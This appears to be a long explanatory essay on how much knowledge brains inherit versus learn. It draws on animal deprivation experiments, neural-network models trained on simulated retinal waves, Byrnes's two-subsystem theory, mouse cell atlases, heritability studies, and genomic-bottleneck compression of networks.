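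In the main experiment, the team used tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical impulses neurons use to signal over distance. They kept fish in the drug from 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity begins, until day six. In the first hour after the fish came out, only 55 per cent of their turns were correct. The figure rose to 75 per cent by two hours, 89 per cent by six hours and 93 per cent by a day, although the fish recovered in the dark.

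The drug wearing off explains that rise better than the fish rapidly wiring themselves up once their neurons could fire. Barabási and colleagues imaged the brains of three fish as they woke for the first time. If the cells were learning, they should have responded to motion in any direction at first and only later come to prefer one. Instead, each cell's preference appeared along with its first responses. Normal fish that had spent just one hour in the drug showed the same pattern. They also took time to recover, about 45 minutes on average compared with 90 for the fish waking for the first time.

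The fish had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders. They also swam less than half as often as normal fish, so the circuits that set the pace of swimming may need early activity. Under tricaine, neurons still released small amounts of transmitter at random and could still exchange slower calcium signals, which Barabási and colleagues think are probably essential for building a brain. Their result rules out impulses as the source of this circuit's wiring, but not all communication between cells.

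Even with those limits, the experiment is strong evidence against the view that evolution passes on only ways of learning. The circuit distinguishes left from right, accumulates evidence over several seconds and steers the body accordingly. In effect, it encodes the fact that a fish whose surroundings all slide sideways is probably being carried along by the water.

Other zebrafish abilities depend more on experience. *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum* cites work in which temporary darkness left larvae worse at hunting long afterwards. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the main visual area of the fish's brain develops its basic pattern of connections without input from the eyes, but vision affects the fine structure. The basic pattern may be enough for following a moving scene, whereas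 catching prey needs precision.

### Closed eyes and rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence that experience wires the brain comes from kittens. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a young kitten, and the open eye took over most of the visual cortex. When they closed both eyes before the kitten had first opened them, the cortex stayed surprisingly normal. Barabási and colleagues argue that the first result shows competition between the eyes. Input from an open eye displaces input from a closed one, but when both eyes are closed, each largely keeps its share of the cortex.

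They interpret the rewired ferrets the same way. Surgeons cut off the normal input to the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eyes grew in to replace it, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Many of its cells came to respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly.

This is good evidence that the auditory cortex does not inherit a circuit that can process only sound. It is weaker evidence about how much a normal ferret's visual cortex depends on vision to develop, because the surgery created conditions that never occur in normal development. The ferret results are consistent with the idea that much of the cortex starts with a similar general-purpose circuit, whose details depend on its inputs. The zebrafish result does not contradict this, because the fish's circuit is in older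 parts of the brain and larval fish have nothing quite like a mammal's cortex.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces matter to every monkey from birth, and have for long enough that evolution could have built in some knowledge of them. Two research groups raised monkeys without letting them see faces and reached different conclusions.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When they were then shown photographs, they preferred faces, whether human or monkey, and could tell faces of either kind apart. The monkeys next spent a month seeing only human or only monkey faces. Soon afterwards they could distinguish only the kind they had seen, and they had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other.

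Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether monkeys that never see faces develop face patches, regions of the cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. People in welders' masks raised three monkeys by hand and played with them several times a day. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Normally raised monkeys have four or five face patches by about 200 days of age, but in these three the patches were weak, inconsistent or missing. Their regions for bodies and scenes were normal, and the scans found an average of 311 small volumes of cortex that responded preferentially to hands, compared with 202 in normally raised monkeys. The deficit was therefore specific to faces, which they had never seen. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* adds that later exposure to faces never made the patches as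 strong as in other monkeys.

Sugita's and Arcaro's findings are partly compatible. Normal monkeys prefer to look at faces months before they have any face patches, so an animal could have the preference Sugita found without the face patches Arcaro studied. Telling faces apart may not require inherited knowledge of faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of an image-recognition network. The network could still categorise and distinguish faces without significant loss, using what it had learned from other objects.

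But Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where their monkeys looked, and the deprived ones did not prefer faces, which contradicts Sugita's result. Species could be part of the explanation, because Sugita raised Japanese macaques and Arcaro's group raised rhesus macaques. However, *Face processing in animal models* cites experiments suggesting that three-week-old rhesus infants have a coarse representation of faces without experience. Perhaps the early attraction to faces fades if the monkeys never see any. But Sugita's monkeys kept theirs for at least six months, so fading alone doesn't explain the conflict well either.

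Margaret Livingstone, who led the work with the masked carers, supports a model in which regions below the cortex drive the earliest looking at faces and the cortex later takes over, but she rejects the idea of an inherited template of a face (Livingstone, 2018). A crude attraction would be enough to make an infant look at faces, and the cortex could then learn the rest. If infants inherit any knowledge of faces, it is probably far less than adult monkeys have.

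### Chicks with a controlled view of the world

Newborn monkeys are helpless, which limits what researchers can test at birth, but chicks can walk within hours of hatching. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises them in chambers with video screens for walls, so the researchers control every object the chicks see.

In one experiment, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that rotated through only 60 degrees. In the second week it could approach either that object, now at an unfamiliar angle, or a new object. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of view. This is difficult because turning one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other.

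In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) gave the same views to artificial networks to find out how much inherited knowledge the task requires. They built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images per condition from a simulated chick's viewpoint. At ten images per second, that is a little over two hours of looking, though the networks went through the images 100 times. The networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. These networks have no built-in information about objects, or even about which patches are neighbours.

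Their learning rule was that views close together in time probably show the same thing. If *z*ₜ is the network's internal description of the image at time *t*, training reduced

loss = −log [ (e^(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁)/*τ*) + e^(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₂)/*τ*)) ÷ Σₖ e^(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₖ)/*τ*) ]

where sim measures how alike two descriptions are, *τ* is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss falls as each description becomes more like those of the next two images and less like the rest. Images that follow one another usually differ in angle but not in object, so the network learns to ignore the angle.

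Most of the trained transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, but the comparison favours the transformers. The researchers scored them by adding a simple classifier and training it on labelled pictures of both objects, whereas the chicks received no labels and did not see the second object during their first week. A version without labels did better than chance. Convolutional networks, which have the layout of neighbouring points built in, beat the transformers by 7.3 per cent. Inherited knowledge of space therefore seems to help with recognising an object from new angles without being essential, and the rule about time seems to account for most of the ability.

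Other chick experiments point to a more specific inheritance. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks expect a hidden object to stay where it went. Eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. Then two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid over the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight followed the correct screen. Each chick was tested in more than 700 trials, so these preferences are unlikely to be due to chance.

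The researchers then tried to teach chicks the opposite. Four chicks grew up watching the object disappear behind one screen and always reappear from behind the other. They saw thousands of these events, which were as predictable as normal ones, and never saw a normal disappearance. The groups were tiny, but in the test all four chicks went to the screen where the object had vanished, as did all four chicks raised with normal events.

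A learning system that started without expectations should have picked up the pattern. One possibility is that a chick's learning rules favour continuous motion too strongly for four days of evidence to overturn. The blog post *Woods new preprint on object permanence* suggests that the behaviour could instead come from a brainstem circuit that keeps track of places worth approaching and does not learn. Experience can still affect the behaviour, however, as Wood and colleagues cite impaired object permanence in chicks that grew up watching objects jump about in plain sight.

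### Training before birth

Retinal waves could supply part of this prior. Each wave is a connected patch of activity that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that a brain learning from such waves inside the egg would come to expect objects to move continuously.

*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) is the laboratory's latest test of what networks can learn from waves. The researchers generated up to 160,000 images of waves with a simulator set to match recordings from chicks, then trained transformers on them with the same rule about time. The networks came to resemble a newborn's visual system in three ways: early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and units in later layers responded to larger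 areas of the image. None of this appeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

The edges and the growing areas are the more convincing results. Waves contain no information about colour, so they give a network little basis for grouping anything by colour. The networks were also never tested for object permanence. Waves don't pass behind screens, so a network could learn from them that things move smoothly but not, directly, that hidden things still exist.

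A chick's genome would still have to specify the waves, the learning rule and the layers, so Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that genes don't need to be given a central role in organising the newborn visual system. The model also doesn't show that brains use this method where another would work, and the zebrafish in tricaine wired up their motion circuit without waves. The experiment does show a compact way to pass on a prior. The smallest network has 23 million weights, which would take 92 megabytes to store at four bytes each, more than most estimates of all the DNA that selection maintains in humans. A wave generator needs only a few settings and the weights can start at random, so a genome that builds such a generator passes on training data instead of finished weights.

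### Skills with no evolutionary history

Genomes pass on some knowledge. They supply sequences of action, such as building a web or digging an escape tunnel, and links between sensation and movement, as in the zebrafish. Newborn zebras, which Karpathy mentioned to Patel, can gallop with their herd. Chicks inherit an expectation about hidden objects. These inherited leanings differ in strength. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) contrasts fixed patterns of action, which are strong and inflexible, with early preferences, which are weak and easily changed by experience.

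All this knowledge concerns conditions that stayed the same for many generations, because selection can build a wiring rule only if animals with that rule keep leaving more offspring. An animal therefore can't inherit knowledge of things particular to its own life, such as what its mother looks like or how its barn is laid out.

Letters are stable enough for reading to be innate, but writing is too recent, at only about 5,000 years old, or 200 human generations. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, selection could have added 58 bits to the genome in that time, about enough to store seven letters of plain text. A higher rate would allow more, but until recently most people could not read, so skill at reading can have made little difference to how many children they had. The same goes for chess, algebra and programming. People may differ genetically in how easily they learn these things,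 but only because the relevant genes affect older abilities.

Yet the brain regions that respond to text are in much the same place from one reader to the next. Arcaro and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require inherited knowledge of letters. Newborn monkeys already have a map of the visual field throughout their visual system, and how an animal looks at something determines which part of the map that thing activates. Readers look straight at words, so text repeatedly activates the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze, and a region for text can form there.

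## Cell atlases and the idea that the genome mainly specifies goals

What an animal inherits may differ from one part of its brain to another. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that most of the brain starts out useless and has to learn, while a small remainder works from birth. He criticizes Zador and others for discussing innateness as if the whole brain were alike. On his view, most inherited knowledge takes the form of reflexes, drives and rewards, which direct the learning of everything else.

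### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes's learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. The cortex and the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10. His steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones.

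Byrnes says a brain region "learns from scratch" if its output at first helps the animal no more often than chance would. The genome can still supply the region's learning rules, its large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each part learns. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would satisfy his definition, though he doubts there are that many. His claim that the cortex learns from scratch therefore doesn't limit how much of the genome goes into building it.

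In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", programmers' term for code that implements specific practical rules, such as which forms a company must attach to a tax return in California. A brain's equivalents might include getting goosebumps when cold, or contracting certain muscles to vomit. Some of these circuits produce behaviour without help from the learning subsystem. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

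Other steering circuits send rewards and different kinds of training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain how squirrels and humans can learn such different things with similar learning algorithms. In his simplified example, the brainstem rewards squirrels for burying nuts and humans for gaining social status.

Experience can change the steering subsystem too. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus. Byrnes treats this as a counter, with perhaps one adjustable value, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

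Research on newborns provides some support for his division. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and only gradually begins to do so over the first year and beyond. Behaviour in older infants is harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

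### Concepts without a fixed address

If people learn their concepts, evolution has difficulty attaching feelings to those concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that evolution can't make people afraid of death by wiring fear to the neurons that represent death, because that concept probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain.

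Byrnes makes the same argument in a comment on Miller (2022), *The heritability of human values*. Most people's concept of death may be in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even the same millimetre, but it is unlikely to use the same neurons. Young children have no such concept, and some cultures might have two. Byrnes doubts that humans are born with a fear of death, but says that any such fear would have to develop indirectly, probably through learning.

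A genome has plenty of room for the addresses of a few neurons, since picking out one among a hundred billion takes only about 37 bits. But the right address differs from person to person, so even a much larger genome would not solve this difficulty.

Because of the same difficulty, Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but evolution cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit, because what the mouse learns determines which neurons represent the shapes. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can detect such shapes with inherited wiring. Byrnes therefore rejects the view that having two visual systems is a sign of clumsy design.

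### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Learned predictors could connect the two subsystems. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors, and Adam Marblestone explained them to Patel using the example of a spider:

1. Something small and dark suddenly moves towards a child. An inherited circuit in the superior colliculus detects it, and the child flinches.
2. Neurons in the hypothalamus signal that a flinch has happened. The flinch also counts as a negative reward, so the child learns to avoid similar situations.
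3. A group of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, receives signals from much of the cortex. It learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active there a moment earlier.
4. The cortex, meanwhile, has learned a concept of spiders that becomes active at the sight of one, in a room known to have them, or on hearing the word. Because this concept is often active just before a flinch, its connections to the predictor grow stronger.
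5. Later, someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the concept, the concept activates the predictor, and the predictor triggers the inherited reaction, although the child has seen nothing move.

A simple textbook learning rule can do the third and fourth steps. Let *x*ᵢ be the recent activity of input *i*, and *w*ᵢ the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction is *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. If *f* is 1 when a flinch follows and 0 when it does not, each connection changes by

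Δ*w*ᵢ = *η*(*f* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

where *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose that *η* is 0.2, all connections start at zero, and the spider concept is the only active input. After three encounters that end in a flinch, its connection strength rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. Inputs that were silent do not change.

The genome has to supply the detector, the flinch, the learning rule and a predictor with access to many cortical neurons. The predictor then learns which of those neurons are useful, so the genome doesn't need to specify where the spider concept is.

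Under the simple rule, each harmless mention of the word "spider" would weaken the connection, and people hear the word far more often than a spider runs at them. After one such mention, 0.49 falls to 0.39. A working version needs a further rule for when the absence of a flinch should count as an error.

In an essay for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone writes that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mainly in the striatum and closely related regions. Each would predict a different innate reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Evolution could have supplied a crude reaction to social threat and a predictor that learns what tends to precede it, but not the concept of a scientist.

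A related idea has worked in a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which Marblestone describes. The program started with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labelled the likely cause of the movement as a hand. With a built-in face detector to locate the eyes, it could then learn to tell where someone was looking, using people's tendency to look at their hands. These few innate cues were enough for the program to learn concepts that had not been programmed into it.

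### How much information goals require

Patel suggested to Marblestone that one-line reward functions could explain how such a small genome builds such a capable brain, since even a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone agreed and added that learned predictors make the scheme even more compact, because they can extend a crude inherited rule for fearing skittering objects to mentions of them in books and conversations.

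Byrnes guesses that describing the human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while listing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. At 50 characters a line and one byte a character, 5,000 lines would occupy 250 kilobytes, less than half a per cent of the 60 to 85 megabytes that selection appears to maintain in the human genome.

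But lines of code are short partly because they call other code. The chess program AlphaZero receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and this rule fits on one line only because the program already contains the rules of chess and can recognise checkmate. An animal that flinches at spiders needs a spider detector, a connection from it to the muscles, and some way of building both from DNA. Patel pointed out that each reaction would have to connect to the steering subsystem's own visual system. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated, and took it as a further reason to expect that much of the genome's information about the brain specifies that subsystem's wiring.

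Marblestone's proposal therefore makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that inherited goals take up far less space in the genome than a list of what an adult knows, is very likely true. The second, that they take up more space than the inherited instructions for learning, depends on how complicated those instructions are. He supports the second claim with counts of cell types. He reasons that evolution can connect particular neurons without learning only if they carry different surface proteins or follow some other special wiring rule, so a region full of inherited circuits should contain many types of neuron.

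### What the mouse atlases found

To make a cell atlas, researchers read the RNA in individual cells to see which genes each cell is using. They then sort the cells into types by gene activity and map where each type occurs. Several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain in 2023. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews four of them, which together identify thousands of distinct types.

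Neurons are most varied in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex) and the pallidum, a deep region next to the striatum. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but their subdivisions mostly contain the same types, with modest local differences. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be at least as varied as the retina, which has dozens of types with specialised jobs. The retina researcher Richard Masland once suggested that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types.

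Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, of the Broad Institute and Harvard, think a learning region gains capacity by adding more copies of the same circuit, while a steering region gains new functions by adding new types of neuron. Their example of a steering function is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while responding to breathing and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. That circuit would be of little use for vomiting, so each such behaviour needs its own neurons.

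To compare the subsystems, they plotted the number of neuron types in each region of the mouse brain against its number of neurons. The types came from the 2023 atlas by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, and the neuron counts from the Blue Brain Cell Atlas, an earlier estimate of how many cells each region contains. They describe the relationship as a power law:

*T* = *aN*ᵇ

where *T* is the number of types, *N* is the number of neurons, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and if it is above 1, they increase faster. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types. With an exponent of 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many.

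Chen and Macosko report an exponent below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. They give neither the values nor margins of error in the text, so it is hard to judge how strongly the data support the figure for steering regions. Their explanation doesn't require an exponent above 1. If a steering region were only a collection of small circuits, each with its own types, doubling the number of circuits would double both the neurons and the types, and the exponent would be exactly 1. An exponent above 1 means that larger steering regions have fewer neurons per type, which separate circuits alone would not produce.

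The points on the graph are also brain regions of one species, so they do not show how brains changed as they evolved, though differences between regions can be related to those changes. Chen and Macosko say that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about six million years, mostly through extra cell division, which needs few new instructions.

### How regions are assigned

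The comparison depends on which regions count as learning and which as steering. Byrnes originally put the pallidum and the thalamus in the learning subsystem, which by that definition made up 96 per cent of the brain. He removed both in 2024, explaining that parts of the pallidum are essentially an extension of a brainstem system and that the thalamus does more than assist the cortex. These reasons are reasonable, but he made the change after the atlases had found both regions to be unusually diverse. Chen and Macosko count the pallidum as steering and leave the thalamus out of both definitions.

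They also credit Byrnes with inspiring the two-subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper is not an independent test of his categories. An independent test would have to assign regions by some other criterion, such as whether they work at birth, before counting their cell types. The basic contrast would probably hold, since moving the pallidum and thalamus would not make the cortex diverse or the hypothalamus uniform. The exponents could change more easily, because they also depend on where anatomists draw boundaries. If half the cortex contains the same types as the whole, dividing it more finely adds points with fewer neurons but just as many types, which flattens the line.

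### What the number of types measures

The number of cell types is only an indirect measure of genomic information. Cell types differ in which combination of the same genes they use, so a new type may take a few changes to regulatory DNA or many. RNA from adult cells also gives an incomplete picture of development, since a neuron may stop making the proteins that guided its axon once the axon reaches its target.

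A rough calculation suggests that a genome could easily hold a table of connections between thousands of cell types. If a mouse has 5,000 types and, as in the matched part of the fly brain, 4.3 per cent of the possible type-to-type connections exist, the table would take about 0.8 megabytes when encoded as a graph. The mouse genome has about 60 megabytes of constrained DNA. Like the fly's table, the mouse's leaves out the instructions for making each type.

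Inherited structure doesn't always require many cell types either. Gradients, like those that set up the retina's map, can send neurons of one type to different places. A cortex with few cell types might still inherit a detailed arrangement that counting cell types wouldn't reveal.

A variety of cell types does not show that a region specifies goals. The retina has dozens of types, but it processes images and does not generate reward signals. The circuits for breathing and swallowing are also innate, and an animal needs them whatever its goals are. The atlases are good evidence that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many specialised circuits, but this does not show that most inherited information about the brain consists of goals.

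Experiments on individual circuits give more direct evidence that some of those neurons specify goals. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. Marblestone points to songbirds, whose dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer than expected to the song the bird is copying. When a male sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. One would expect this arrangement if separate signals train separate predictors, though Marblestone says that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

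### How much structure the cortex starts with

Byrnes also argues for learning from scratch on the basis of random wiring. In the cerebellum, tens of billions of granule cells combine incoming signals, and he thinks each cell receives a random selection of the signals nearby. If so, evolution cannot usefully set the next layer of connections in advance, because what any particular granule cell will represent is unpredictable. The same problem applies to the fly's Kenyon cells, whose inputs are largely random.

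Jan, a commenter on Byrnes's post, accepts this argument for the cerebellum and the fly but doubts that it applies to the cortex. Neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer tend to respond to similar things, so even random connections between neighbours would carry predictable information. Jan also asks why evolution would not build in a response to edges, which have been useful for as long as there have been eyes. When experimenters sewed animals' eyelids shut before the animals had seen anything, cells in the visual cortex still responded to edges at particular angles.

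Byrnes asked whether that would happen without retinal waves. Jan replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves have trouble following moving stripes. This makes it plausible that the cortex learns about edges from the waves, as the artificial networks trained on simulated waves did. Byrnes allows for such learning before birth, but this makes his hypothesis harder to test, because a newborn's cortical abilities are evidence against it only if researchers can rule out earlier learning.

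Jan's most important objection is that the distinction between inherited weights and inherited learning rules may matter less than it seems. In an extreme case, a learning rule could begin by setting every weight to its adult value, so the animal would inherit everything even though its weights started out random. Real learning rules are nothing like that, but they can favour some results so strongly that almost any normal experience produces them. Another commenter, Jon Garcia, adds that the cortex generates its own patterns of activity, which may already reflect regularities such as the tendency of causes to act on things nearby.

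Byrnes agrees that the learning subsystem can have strong inherited biases. He cites convolutional networks, which start with random weights but have a layout that makes local patterns easy to learn. Once both sides accept this, they mostly disagree about how specific the biases are. "From scratch" is a misleading name for a system with very specific biases.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects to these ideas in *The heritability of human values*. His main target is shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how people learn their values, starting from simple inherited rewards. Miller argues that values are heritable. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49, and puts the heritability of political values at about 0.4. Heritability also tends to rise with age, whereas he thinks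 shard theory implies that it should fall as people gain experience. He adds that genes influence the structure of both the cortex and deeper brain regions.

Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences:

*h*² = *V*(genetic) ÷ *V*(total)

Heritability does not measure how much of a trait the genome specifies. Almost everyone has two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of having two legs is low because accidents cause most of the exceptions. Conversely, playing basketball can be heritable because genes that affect height also affect who plays, even though the genome does not contain the rules of the game.

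Byrnes accepts the twin studies and explains them through inherited differences in reward. Someone whose rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing may grow up without encountering any. As an adult, she encounters more ideas and has more choice over her surroundings, so her views come to fit her inherited leanings and heritability rises. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism. Pope replies that shard theory restricts how genes can influence values, not how much, and he guesses that genes explain roughly half the variation.

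Miller also rejects Turner's argument about the location of concepts. He writes that evolution never had to examine a finished spine to work out how to build one, because genes that happened to build better spines spread. That is true, but a spine forms in the same place in every embryo, while the location of the neurons for a learned concept varies from brain to brain. His stronger point, which he credits to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is that evolution can rely on regular features of the world to complete an adaptation. Calling the result "learned" may discourage researchers from asking what it evolved to do.

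The genetic evidence counts against the simplest version of the proposal, in which people inherit different goals but much the same learning machinery. Chen and Macosko cite large studies that trace much of the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to neurons in the cortex and striatum. These disorders affect what people believe and want, though they are not themselves values, and the relevant genes appear to act largely within the learning subsystem.

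## Compressing trained networks through a small artificial genome

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to study which abilities survive when a genome shrinks, an experiment they can't run on a chick. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. They then measured the larger network's innate performance, meaning how well it did a task before any training of its own. They also trained it further to see whether the generated weights helped it perform, learn, or both.

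### Two networks trained in turn

The larger network does the task. Shuvaev and colleagues call it the p-network, after "phenotype", the body and behaviour that a genome produces. The smaller g-network, or genomic network, takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every connection produces the whole p-network.

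A label is a string of binary digits, each representing whether one kind of molecule is present on the neuron's surface. The g-network corresponds to the binding rules for these molecules in a developing brain. The labels take up no space in the genome because they follow a fixed numbering scheme that a program can reproduce.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
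2. The g-network trains on the p-network's new weights until it can roughly predict each one from the two labels. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to pick up regularities.
3. The g-network generates a full set of weights, which replace those in the p-network.
4. The p-network trains again from this new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The image experiments used 500 rounds.

Each round represents a generation. The p-network that comes out of the third step is a newborn, and the training that follows is its lifetime. The goal is a genome *G* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

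*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

*E*₀ is the p-network's error rate before training, *H* is the amount of information in the genome, and *γ* sets the penalty for a larger genome. Shuvaev and colleagues use the number of parameters in the g-network in place of *H*. In practice they fix that number and minimise the error. The formula doesn't reward learning quickly, so a genome can do well only by building a network that works before training.

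### Counting the genome for handwritten digits

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The p-network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then 800 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Counting one threshold for each unit after the inputs, it has

784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 800 + 10 = 636,010 parameters.

Every neuron has a label of ten binary digits. For a pixel, five of them give its column and five its row. Two labels make 20 digits, so the g-network has 20 inputs, followed by layers of 30, 10 and 1 units. Its weights and thresholds come to

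(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951.

One network of this size generates the connections from the pixels to the middle layer, and a second generates those from the middle layer to the outputs. A third, with layers of 10, 5 and 1, generates the middle layer's thresholds and has 61 parameters. The genome stores the ten output thresholds directly, since a network to generate them would be bigger than the list. The total is

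2 × 951 + 61 + 10 = 1,973 parameters,

and 636,010 ÷ 1,973 gives a 322-fold compression.

Before any training, the p-network built from this genome correctly identified 94 per cent of digits that were not used to produce it. A network with random weights gets 10 per cent, and a fully trained one about 98. With a smaller genome of 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the p-network got 79 per cent.

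As a control, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, keeping their values but changing their positions. Accuracy fell to chance, so the knowledge of digits was in the arrangement. But the shuffled network still learned much faster once training began. A good mix of large and small weights apparently makes learning easier, even though it contains no information about digits.

Compression also changed the form of the learned knowledge. In an ordinary trained network, the main patterns in the weights looked like filters for individual digits, but in the compressed network they looked more like edge detectors, which are useful for many digits. A small genome can encode a few reusable patterns more easily than ten separate digit filters.

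### A head start without faster learning

Shuvaev and colleagues next tried CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. The p-network was convolutional, with nine layers and 1,369,738 parameters. A genome of 14,958 parameters, 92 times smaller, gave it an initial accuracy of 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training. The method also compressed networks for two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256.

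The researchers compared the later progress of these networks with that of networks starting from random weights. When they shifted each learning curve sideways so that its first point met the curve for random weights, the two curves coincided. A network that started at 76 per cent improved from there just as a random network does after training to 76 per cent. Starting from the genome's weights let the network skip the early part of training but did not change the pace of the rest, which surprised the researchers.

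A head start still matters for survival, as Zador argued, and Shuvaev and colleagues put his argument into a simple model:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)[1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))]

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, *c*(*t*) is the share of its responses that are correct, and *α* is how dangerous mistakes are. If *α* is 0.1, a newborn that is right 94 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving the first step, while one that is right 10 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance. In the simulation, animals with high innate performance replaced the pure learners within several dozen generations. This result is unsurprising because innate ability has no disadvantages in the model, and the researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

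Changing the task gives a better idea of what the genome contained. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as the digits but shows ten kinds of clothing. A p-network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

Moving from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. The network needed about 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, to learn the task from random weights, but only about one when it started from a complete CIFAR-10 network. A CIFAR-10 network generated from the genome did equally well, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters than the complete network.

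The researchers then transferred a few layers at a time and left the others random. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the uncompressed layer. The compressed version also beat the direct copy when they transferred the first two layers. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

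This pattern makes sense if early layers detect simple features that most photographs share, such as edges, while the last layers are specific to the original ten categories. A network learning to read house numbers could then reuse the edge detectors, but would be hindered by layers trained to tell cats from aeroplanes.

Shuvaev and colleagues say in their abstract that compression improves transfer for complex problems but not for simple ones. The evidence for that contrast is thin because it comes from only two pairs of image collections. The researchers used a two-layer network for one pair and a nine-layer convolutional network for the other, so either the problem or the network could account for the difference.

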